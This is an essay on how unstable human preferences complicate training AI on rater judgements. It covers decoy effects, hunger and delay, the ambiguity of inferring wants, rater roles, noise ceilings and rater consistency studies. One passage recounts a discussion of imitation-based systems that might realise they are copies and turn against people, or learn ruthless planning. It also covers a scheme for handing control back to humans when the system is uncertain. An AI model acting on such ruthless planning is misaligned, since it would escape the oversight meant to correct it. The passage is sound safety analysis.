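Joel Huber and colleagues, who first reported the decoy effect in 1982, replied that it occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse, don't already have a strong favourite, and don't find the decoy repellent. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the 27 studies, whose decoys included a mouldy orange. The only significant result among them came from a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water", a decoy that made its target less popular. But the complaint doesn't explain the results for gambles. The same decoy worked when the odds were shown as percentages and failed when they were shown as wheels, although people who estimated the odds from the wheels got them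 about right.

A poor third reply probably does little to change a rater's choice between two other chatbot replies, because reading replies is more like tasting drinks than comparing rows of numbers. The risk of such a change would be greater if the screen also showed numerical quality scores. Frederick and colleagues tested decoys but not compromise options, so their results provide little evidence about whether raters favour the reply of medium length.

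Practice weakens preference reversal, at least in markets. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, still found it in the first round of an auction. Slovic credits them and another team with finally eliminating it through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, while Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Cox and Grether reduced it. These experimental conditions are unusual. Raters also repeat their task many times, but they don't lose money when a score contradicts an earlier choice.

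### Hunger and delay

Preferences also change with the state of a person's body, even when the question stays the same. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later at a stated time. They could choose fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and the delivery was also set for one of those two times. On the delivery day, the researchers pretended to have no record of the first choice and let everyone choose again.

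| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Unhealthy choice in advance | Unhealthy choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 44% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the number of people who switched.)

People took their future hunger into account. Those who expected to be hungry at delivery were over 30 percentage points more likely to order an unhealthy snack. That makes sense, because a hungry person may need more than an apple. But being hungry at the time of ordering also added about 20 points, although that hunger would be long gone when the snack came. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, a failure to imagine oneself in a different state. (Time of day is an imperfect stand-in for hunger, since people are also more tired at five o'clock.)

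Hunger may affect decisions unrelated to food. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non food rewards* (2019) reports that hungry people were less willing to wait both for food and for rewards they couldn't eat, although another fasting experiment found that hungry people were more willing to wait for money.

Delay changed choices the most. About half of the employees ordered an unhealthy snack in advance, but 83% took one on the day. About 70 of the 99 who had first chosen fruit switched, compared with about five of the 101 who had first chosen something unhealthy.

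A common model explains this by giving extra weight to the present. The value of an option is

U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the benefit now, u₁ and u₂ are benefits in later periods, and β is a number below 1 that shrinks everything except the present. In an example from Read and van Leeuwen, β is 0.5. A healthy option gives a benefit of 25 in the period when it arrives and 200 in the next, and an unhealthy one gives 100 in each. If they arrive now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. If both arrive one period later, β shrinks every benefit, and the healthy option wins by 112.5 to 100. The person's tastes are the same in both cases, and only the delay differs.

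Bad predictions can't explain all of the switching. Employees who were hungry both times, or satisfied both times, could predict how they would feel from their current appetite, and they still switched towards the unhealthy snacks. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The employees wanted their future selves to show more self-control than they were willing to show in the present.

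### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

Psychologists and economists have drawn different conclusions from these findings. Slovic thinks that people facing a complex, important or unfamiliar decision are often like the baseball umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". They have no master list of preferences to consult, so they put an answer together from whatever is at hand, such as a convenient starting number or a reason that is easy to defend.

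This account explains preference reversal well, because pricing a bet gives people a number to start from, while choosing between bets makes them look for a reason. But almost any result can look like construction after the fact. Query theory, which Weber and Johnson (2009) review in *Mindful Judgment and Decision Making*, is easier to test. According to query theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, and the reasons they recall first make opposing reasons harder to recall. People who own a mug, for example, usually demand more for it than others will pay. On this view, owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, and buyers think first of reasons to keep their money. When Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) had both groups list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared.

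Plott tried and failed to get rid of preference reversal, and in 1996 he proposed that people do have preferences but need experience to discover them. In his view, people answer on impulse when a task is unfamiliar, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, their answers settle on what they wanted all along. The auctions support this, since reversals were common at the start and faded with repetition.

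But a market in which inconsistent people lose money could make them consistent even if they had no preference to discover. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that people's bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If each person were uncovering a private preference, other people's prices should not affect their bids. Experience doesn't always make choices stable either. The employees in Amsterdam had been choosing snacks all their lives, and most of those who ordered fruit still changed their minds.

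Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, takes a position between these two. He had helped to establish the compromise effect, but he argues that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on how they are asked and can exist even for products that don't exist yet. These preferences matter most when people experience a product directly. The word "medium" on a label may help to sell a pillow, but buyers will find out whether they like it by sleeping on it for a few nights. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, Simonson also thinks that researchers have exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, by choosing methods that produce large effects but sacrifice realism. Frederick and colleagues' later results on decoys fit this criticism.

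In *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), Bettman, Luce and Payne object that the meaning of "inherent" is unclear. They also argue that a constructed preference can be stable. Someone who builds an answer from the same considerations every time will keep giving the same answer. This may be why people's patience scores barely changed over a month. Construction can also affect the experience itself, as well as the prediction of it. If a wine tastes better to people who think it is expensive, tasting it doesn't reveal a context-free preference.

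The reply is persuasive about the word "inherent", but it doesn't refute Simonson's practical claim that context influences judgements of abstract descriptions more than judgements of things people can try. For collecting data, this matters more than whether a stable answer existed beforehand. A rater who has used a piece of code or followed a recipe can judge it better than one who has only read it, but raters mostly just read.

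### When a change of answer is reasonable

These changes make sense when the new context affects what the option will do for the person, and are mistakes otherwise. Hunger at delivery is a reason to order a different snack because it affects how much good the snack will do, but hunger a week earlier, when ordering, is not. In the draft-comment example, the purpose of the draft is a reason to want blunt or gentle comments, but being asked to score replies instead of picking one is no reason to rank them differently.

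The effect of extra options is harder to judge, because they can carry information. In a well-known example from decision theory, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak, then switches to steak after learning that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The steak is the same, but the diner now has evidence that the cook is skilled. Someone buying a camera might likewise take a $470 model as a sign that $240 is not an extravagant price. Frederick and colleagues' decoy added no such information when the odds and prizes were already given as numbers.

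Another approach is to show people both of their answers and ask whether they stand by them. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 of the students who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood how someone could use their answers to take their points. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. But the interviewers pressed harder the longer a student held out, so some of the nine may have given in without being convinced.

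Neither approach settles what the employees in Amsterdam really wanted, because calling either choice their true preference means deciding which moment should count. A week ahead, many would have defended choosing the fruit, but at the moment of delivery most wanted the chocolate. The chocolate had the same calories on both days, but the pleasure of eating it was a real benefit, and on delivery day it was available immediately.

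## Deciding which preferences a system should learn

Suppose a developer builds an assistant to order snacks for the employees in Amsterdam, and one of them always orders fruit a week ahead but takes chocolate on the day. With more records of this person's choices, the developer could predict the next one better but would still not know which snack the assistant should order.

### Opposite wants can produce the same behaviour

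*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of this problem. It describes a person as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, which many different pairs of planner and reward function can produce.

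Here are four accounts of the employee:

| Account | How the employee chooses | Values a week ahead | Values on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the option with the highest value | Fruit 1, chocolate 0 | Fruit 0, chocolate 1 |
| Perfectly irrational | Takes the option with the lowest value | Fruit −1, chocolate 0 | Fruit 0, chocolate −1 |
| No wants | Orders fruit, then takes chocolate, whatever the values | Both 0 | Both 0 |
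| Weak-willed | Takes the best option in advance, but gives in to chocolate on the day | Fruit 1, chocolate 0 | Fruit 1, chocolate 0 |

Most people would probably favour the weak-willed account, but all four predict the same choices. Each account calls for a different assistant, because the rational employee is happy with the present pattern, the perfectly irrational one would like it reversed, the weak-willed one would like fruit both times, and the one with no wants doesn't care.

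Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. A wrong guess can also lead to a large loss. Whatever a system does, there is some possible set of preferences under which its loss is at least half the worst loss any system could cause.

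The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more general formula with an extra number, here written λ, for how reliably people choose what they value. With two options it becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ(u(a) − u(b)))

At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they pick the better option more reliably. If raters choose *a* over *b* 73% of the time, the data fit equally well whether λ = 1 and *a* scores one point higher than *b*, or λ = −1 and *a* scores one point lower. The standard reward model sets λ to 1 before any data are collected, which assumes that raters tend to choose what they value more. This assumption is sensible, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it.

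### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every account must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The rational, perfectly irrational and no-wants accounts barely exceed this minimum, because each takes the behaviour as given and adds a line or two, such as "give the value 1 to whatever the person does". Reversing the signs in both parts of an account also takes little code, so a correct description of someone's wants is about as simple as one in which they want the opposite.

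A believable account is probably longer, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. These prices are part of the behaviour, but a believable account must also state how far off each one was. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In another study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants differed over which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

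This last part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody can prove that a believable account is complex without first defining what makes an account believable. Program length also depends on the programming language. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that measuring complexity by running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

People nevertheless work out each other's wants every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which observation alone can't supply. They use a hand of poker to show that the same action can be sensible under opposite goals. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding, which makes sense if she wants money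 and expects to win because the odds favour her. It also makes sense if she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and expects to lose because he seems so confident.

Watching Alice play other hands or knowing how she reached her decision would help, but an observer would still need assumptions to interpret that evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. Perfect irrationality is easy to rule out because nobody believes in it, but it is harder to choose between accounts that reasonable people believe, such as that the employee is weak-willed or that the employee's tastes differ from day to day.

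### Four possible targets

The easiest target is people's choices as they make them. Nobody has to judge whether another adult is making a mistake, and a developer can test the system against the next choice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is often a good enough approximation, but they point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that choices can rest on false information, and that people adapt their preferences to what their circumstances allow. A developer who copies choices also still has to decide which answer counts when someone chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, and whether earlier or later preferences count if the system itself influences people.

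A second option is to correct the choices with an explicit model of error. For example, someone may walk to a closed café because they want coffee and don't know it has closed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences and biases together, including a pull towards immediate rewards. With the snack formula from Read and van Leeuwen, a model that allows only for random error scores the snacks equally, because each was chosen once. A model that includes the extra weight on the present can explain the switch and infer that the healthy option is worth more in total, by 225 to 200. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that a system that only imitates people can at best match them, while one that has learned their goals could do better.

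The weakness is that the modeller decides what counts as an error. If the modeller treats the extra weight on the present as a mistake, the employee's real preference is fruit. But someone ordering a week ahead may fail to imagine how good the chocolate will taste, and a modeller who treats that as the mistake would build a system that recommends chocolate from the same data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a list of known biases omits any that psychologists haven't discovered. Some researchers try to learn the biases from data too, starting from a model of mostly rational choice and letting it adapt. The starting model then acts as a normative assumption, and if it is wrong, the system may infer the wrong preferences with high confidence.

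A developer could instead aim for what people would want if they were informed and had thought it through, which Li calls ideal preferences. This respects people's goals while correcting their factual mistakes. For example, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant doesn't ask about it, but would presumably want to know. However, nobody can observe these preferences, and there may be no single set of them. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, participants suggest that a person's life goals could depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they hear. One participant thinks reading two particular writers in the opposite order would have given him different values, though he hopes his most important goals would survive.

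One participant proposes first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning those values only from lives that go that way. The reply is that this again assumes people make no mistakes about something, in this case how they want to live. The proposer concedes that he is almost certainly mistaken about that too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against using preferences as the final target of alignment. Preferences change and depend on context, so "what the user prefers" may have no fixed meaning for a general-purpose assistant. They would instead align a narrow tool with standards for its task, and a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone affected would negotiate and agree on the terms. A good editor, for instance, asks what a draft is for before commenting, and can do the job well without knowing everything the writer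 wants. In Li's hospital example, nurses may focus on holistic care and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference, although both professions accept principles such as patient autonomy.

Role-based standards work best where a profession has already settled much of what good work involves. For a general assistant, someone still has to write the standards, and the people negotiating them, like everyone else, will give answers that depend on the wording and order of the questions. Li also warns that consulting communities puts the burden on them, and that the quality of the result may depend on the resources they have to take part. Even an assistant that follows the ideal perfectly will need to find out what a particular user wants, so the role limits how preferences are used but doesn't replace them.

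### Copying people without a theory of what they want

Imitation seems to avoid the question of which preferences to learn. A system that copies people needs only a record of their behaviour, which is all the data contain, and not an account of their wants or a list of their errors. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 online discussion, begins with a proposal to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio, and record what they type in response. A system would learn to type what they would have typed. Its operators could then run many fast copies, which might help prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

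One commenter objected that people are fairly harmless only while they have little power over others, and that in unusual circumstances they quickly turn against each other. An accurate copy of a person would do the same, and it would be in unusual circumstances from the start, because it could think faster than any person and might realize it was a copy.

The proposer replied with a version that returns control to humans when the system is unsure. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the humans do next. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the humans choose the action and the system learns from it. Otherwise the system acts alone. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to people always shutting a machine down in an emergency and to people always leaving it running. Watching one emergency would show which is true and provide one bit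 of information, so the humans choose if the threshold is below one bit.

This rule deals with unfamiliar situations, but it does much less about bad or inconsistent behaviour. If the recordings show people reliably behaving badly in some situation, the system learns to predict that behaviour confidently and doesn't ask. Inconsistency doesn't trigger the rule either. In the draft-comment example, a system that has seen thousands of requests may have learned that people give blunt comments 60% of the time. It can't predict whether the next comment will be blunt, but seeing that comment would teach it almost nothing, so it doesn't ask and gives blunt comments 60% of the time itself. When the system does ask, the humans who answer face the same unusual situation that worried the commenter.

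The defence therefore depends on who those humans are. The original proposal specifies happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions, and its proposer later argues that copies of well-adjusted people wouldn't kill everyone, however strange things became. That may well be right, but choosing such people is already a judgement about whose behaviour to copy and what state they should be in, so the normative assumption is now made in recruiting demonstrators rather than in the algorithm.

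An imitator might also fail to copy people accurately. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes how a flexible model trained on human decisions could learn to plan as people do, but without their limits, such as how far ahead they can look. The proposer of the household scheme answered that ruthless planners would have acted differently from the people in the recordings, so training would quickly eliminate them. The counterargument was that neural networks may learn planning in general before they learn its human restrictions, leaving a dangerous period in between. Neither side had experiments to settle the matter. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* also mentions that people may know things about their situation that the imitator doesn't, so the imitator's solution could look very different from theirs. This is the problem of hidden context again, and it applies to ordinary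 shirt-folding robots as much as to imagined households.

### What raters are for

Developers who use preference learning rarely explain why a rater's opinion should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters' opinions, and each role calls for different raters, instructions and checks.

| Role of the rater | A question that suits it | What a changed answer may mean |
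|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | The rater has misread the designers at least once |
| Giving evidence | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The rater is a less reliable witness, or public opinion has moved |
| Exercising authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The rater has made a new decision |

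When raters extend the designers' judgement, they stand in for designers who have no time to assess every reply. The designers can check the raters against their own answers and overrule them. Disagreement is then noise, and taking the majority answer is usually reasonable. But the designers' answers will also contain reversals if their moral verdicts are as unstable as those in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, where about one in seven switched sides within a week. Designers could find these reversals by answering some of the items twice.

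If raters instead give evidence about a fact, instability makes each answer weaker evidence, but adding raters can make up for it. When each of three raters is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. The gain disappears if a misleading question pushes all of them towards the same mistake. When the developer wants to know what a community thinks, disagreement is part of what they are measuring. Coyne recommends giving the reward model the percentage who chose each answer, since a majority vote would make a 55–45 split look unanimous.

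Authority is the least familiar of the roles. Raters in this role act as a kind of small legislature, and their answers count because of who they are, even if there is no correct answer. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such standing. A group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to respect its decisions. A legislature can change its mind without having made an error, so a later answer may replace an earlier one. Answers that change with the wording of the question are more damaging in this role than in the others, because if one wording produces a ban and another doesn't, whoever chose the wording has in effect made the decision.

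Coyne advises developers to split the question of which reply is better into separate dimensions and decide what role raters should play in each. Specialists could judge whether a medical answer is accurate, staff could apply the company's policy on tone, and a representative panel could decide how to handle a contested political topic. This takes more work than a single comparison, but a developer who knows the purpose of a rater's answer also knows whether to average out a disagreement, record it or respect it.

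### How OpenAI now describes its target

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should also inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences.

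The Spec combines several of the targets described above. Instructions fall under choices as made, while the boundaries and professional norms fall under the assistant's role. Informed preferences play a smaller part. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can say so and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

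Under this approach, the assistant would probably remind the employee in Amsterdam that they had ordered fruit and, if they still wanted chocolate, bring the chocolate. It never has to decide which snack the employee really prefers. That is sensible when asking is easy and the person is there to answer, though the outcome then depends on the person's state at that moment. Mowshowitz approves of the Spec's extended discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, but criticizes many of its new examples because their answers are too obvious to show a model what to do in hard cases.

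The Spec also describes how a finished model should behave, but OpenAI still has to train the model to behave that way. During a conversation, a model can ask the user whether a draft is a job application or a poem, but a rater who later compares two replies to that draft usually can't.

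## Collecting human judgements and testing whether they are stable

Most preference datasets hold one answer per rater for each comparison. A single answer can't show whether the rater would give it again next week, or would have given it if the two replies had swapped places on the screen. Developers who want to test this have to plan for it before collection starts, because few raters will be available later to repeat the questions.

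### Designing the collection

The first step is to define the criterion. If raters are asked "Which reply is more helpful?", each has to decide whether helpful means informative, comforting or practical. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking narrower questions instead, such as whether a reply is accurate or complete, and giving raters worked examples. If raters must give an overall verdict, the instructions can set priorities, for instance that accuracy matters more than fluency. The instructions should also include what is known about the user. In the draft-comment example, raters need to know that the draft is a job application to judge the comments without guessing.

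The developer then chooses between ratings and comparisons. Comparisons avoid the problem that one rater's 70 may be another's 50, but ratings show how large a difference is and whether both replies are bad. Because the two methods can produce different rankings, as with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, a developer shouldn't switch halfway through. Having the same raters use both methods on a small sample would show how often the results conflict.

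Raters also need a way to decline, ideally with separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot judge". Without these, people with no view have to invent one, and the developer can't tell their answers from real preferences. But some raters will use the buttons to skip difficult comparisons, so the developer should track who uses them and on which items. Deleting the button responses afterwards would make opinion look more settled than it was.

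The developer should randomise the order of the items and which reply appears on the left. People may still favour the left-hand reply, but this habit won't consistently help one model over another. The developer should also record the circumstances of each answer, including an anonymous ID for the rater, the date, the time taken, the position in the session, the version of the instructions and anything the rater has heard about the system. Any of these could otherwise be a hidden influence on the answers.

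Finally, raters should see some items more than once. Each kind of repeat tests for something different:

| Check | What a changed answer may mean |
|---|---|
| Same item later in the same session | Random error, or no opinion |
| Same item in a session weeks later | A new view or a different situation |
| Same pair with the replies in swapped positions | A habit of favouring one position |
| Same item in different words | A judgement that depends on wording |
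| Same item with a different stated purpose | A preference that depends on the situation |

Random error affects every check in the table, so the first check is the baseline for the rest. If 10% of answers change when raters see exactly the same item again, and 16% change when the wording is different, the new wording accounts for only the extra six percentage points.

Showing raters some items twice is cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. That is enough to estimate how often a group changes its answers on average, but it gives only a rough estimate for any one rater. Among raters who all change 10% of their answers, about 12% will show no changes in 20 repeats and about 13% will show four or more,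 so a cut-off would reward and punish raters for luck. A thorough study roughly doubles the cost, because it retests 20–30% of the items after a week or two, uses two wordings and includes interviews.

None of these checks detects raters who consistently read "helpful" in different ways. One rater may always take it to mean informative and another comforting, and each can answer consistently when questions are repeated. Their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although they may want the same things from a chatbot and have answered different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their verdicts. Developers can also look for items on which two groups differ much more than their other answers would predict. They should rewrite the question if the groups read it differently, but the disagreement is worth keeping if both understand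 it the same way.

### Calculating a noise ceiling

Repeated answers also show the noise ceiling, which is the best accuracy any model could reach given how often people disagree with their own earlier answers. For example, raters choosing between two replies might change 10% of their answers when they see the same pair again within a session, and 18% when they see it two weeks later.

Assume first that nobody's view changes within a session, and that each answer misreports the rater's view with the same probability e, independently of the other answers. Two answers then differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

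2e(1 − e) = 0.10

This gives e ≈ 0.053, so about 5.3% of answers are wrong. The flip rate is nearly twice as high because either of the two answers can be wrong.

Now let c be the share of views that really change over the two weeks. Where the view stays the same, answers still flip 10% of the time. Where it changes, they flip unless exactly one answer is wrong, which makes 90%. So

0.10(1 − c) + 0.90c = 0.18

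and c = 0.10. A model that knew every rater's original view perfectly would predict the later answer correctly if the view lasted and the rater reported it correctly, or if the view changed and the rater made a mistake:

0.90 × 0.947 + 0.10 × 0.053 ≈ 0.86

A model that predicts 80% of the later answers is therefore only six percentage points below the limit of 86%. Getting from 86% to 95% would require information about what changed between sessions, which more data from the first session could not supply.

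These results depend on the assumptions. Raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which hides errors within a session. Errors may also cluster on a few hard items. Both of the alternatives below produce exactly the same flip rates of 10% and 18%:

| Assumption | Average error per answer | Views that changed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and equally likely on every item | 5.3% | 10% | 86% |
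| Raters copy a remembered answer 44% of the time within a session, but never after two weeks | 10% | None | 90% |
| Raters have no view on a fifth of the items and guess, but make no errors on the rest | 10% | 10% of the views they do have | 82% |

The first two rows differ on whether anyone changed their mind. Other complications are harder to quantify. A tired rater may give the same harsh answer twice in one evening and a milder one two weeks later, and the calculation would count this as a change of view. If a confusing sentence misleads someone in the same way every time, repeated ratings won't reveal the error. Spacing repeats far apart, reporting flip rates for each item and adding a third session all help, but the ceiling remains an estimate.

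Joon Sung Park and colleagues built language-model simulations of about 1,000 Americans from long interviews and measured their accuracy relative to people's own consistency. They divided the share of a person's answers that the simulation matched by the share that the person repeated two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, the simulation scores 0.85. The first version of the paper reported a score of about 0.85 for the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

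The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), shows that people answer some kinds of questions more consistently than others. In the second round, a group of 200 people repeated 80% of their answers to the General Social Survey, 58% of their answers to a personality questionnaire and 53% of their choices in economic games. The personality figure understates their consistency, because moving one step along a scale counts as a different answer. When the researchers combined the personality answers into overall trait scores, the scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.88.

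However, predictions of a person's answers can be slightly more accurate than the person's own repeat rate. In the worked example, raters repeat 82% of their answers after two weeks, but a perfect record of their original views predicts 86%, for a score of 1.05 (86/82). This is because comparing two answers involves two chances of error, while comparing a view with an answer involves only one.

When run twice, the interview-based simulations gave the same answer 96% of the time on the General Social Survey, 92% on the personality questionnaire and 89% on the games. A developer who replaced raters with simulations would therefore see high consistency on repeat checks even if the simulations were inaccurate.

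### Kidney allocation over several sessions

Researchers can repeat items both within and between sessions, though keeping people coming back is hard. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the facts and the patients' positions each time so that people would not recognize the repeated choices. Sessions were about two days apart.

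People departed from their own most common answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. This measure differs from the flip rate in the worked example. Someone who departs from their usual answer 6% of the time will disagree with themselves on about 11% of pairs of occasions, and someone who departs from it 20% of the time will do so on 32%. The measure also makes people who have no view look more consistent than they are, since someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would depart from the more common result only 38% of the time on average.

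Answers were less stable when the facts pulled in opposite directions, and among people who took more of the facts into account. The researchers also fitted a simple decision rule to each person's answers in each session and checked whether the rules agreed across sessions. They then compared the 153 people whose answers and rules were both relatively unstable with the 147 whose answers and rules were both stable. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a small language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points.

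Part of that gap is unavoidable. People who change their answers more have a lower noise ceiling, so even a perfect model of their views would predict their answers less accurately. Keswani and colleagues compare raw error rates, so their figures don't show how much a better model could improve the predictions. In three of four comparisons, however, they found that predictions for the unstable group got worse as more choices separated the test data from the training data. Constant random error would not produce this pattern, so some of these people probably changed how they decided.

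It's unclear what a developer should do about such shifts. People with stable answers came to rely more heavily on whichever fact mattered most to them. Their early answers are the better guide if they were later tired and taking shortcuts, but their later answers are better if they were working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. But self-reports also have problems, since the people with the most stable answers rated more of the facts as important than their choices suggested they were using.

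Of the 1,410 people who took part, only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious. If so, the results understate how unstable the judgements of an ordinary pool of raters would be.

### Inconsistent scores in existing datasets

Few existing datasets include planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. They searched for similar items scored by the same person in PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where 100 people score how harmful various requests are. Both datasets use scales of roughly 100 points, and a pair counted as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of pairs (136 of 683) were inconsistent, as were 36% (240 of 673) in PluriHarms. An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity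 threshold, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures.

The PRISM figure is also an imperfect measure of changed answers, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same reply twice. In the others, the prompts were similar but the replies differed, so a rater might reasonably have scored one higher because it was better. When Ghafouri and colleagues also required both replies to come from the same model, 44 cases remained, including the greeting that one rater scored at 10, 50 and 100.

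They sorted these 44 cases themselves and classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. Because they had already selected the cases for being inconsistent, this share doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among raters' answers in general. Their main test was whether they could imagine anyone having a real preference about the content. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk failed this test. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

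PluriHarms allowed a test of how wording affects scores, because it includes three pairs of requests for nearly the same thing in different words. About 17% of the time, a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. For a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores that far apart. But PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from wording and how much is ordinary error.

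Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters, drawn either from the full pool or from the more consistent half. In the appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts for the consistent half and 11 for the inconsistent half, but don't explain how either number leads to 18.6%.

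A bigger difficulty is that this analysis uses "inconsistent" in a different sense. It counts raters as inconsistent if their scores for requests on one theme, such as privacy, vary about as much as their scores for requests picked at random. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent, while someone who condemns them all would look consistent. This may partly explain why the consistent half scored requests 13 points more harmful on average. The result does show that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but a developer should have evidence from exact repeats of the same request before discarding anyone's answers.

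### Raters who defend the wrong choice

Checks on raters sometimes include asking them to explain their answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that people will often explain a choice they didn't make. The experiment used a method from research on "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly switch the option a person picked. Fifty raters recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Raters pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases.

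However, a rater who missed a switch may still have had a preference. In 69 of the 200 cases, the rater's explanation matched the reply they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered their reasons and hadn't looked closely at the new page. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either reply. Raters also had good reason to trust the page's record of what they had selected, especially since the other reply was no longer on the screen. To test whether raters had a preference, Wu could have shown them both replies again and asked them to choose again.

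The remaining 42 explanations are more troubling because they fitted the switched reply. One rater had chosen a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the switch, the rater praised the other reply as specific and accurate, although it describes Lucifer as a planet. Explanations like this are poor evidence of why someone made a choice. The recorded choices may still be right, since nobody switches the replies in normal data collection and the dataset records the one the rater clicked.

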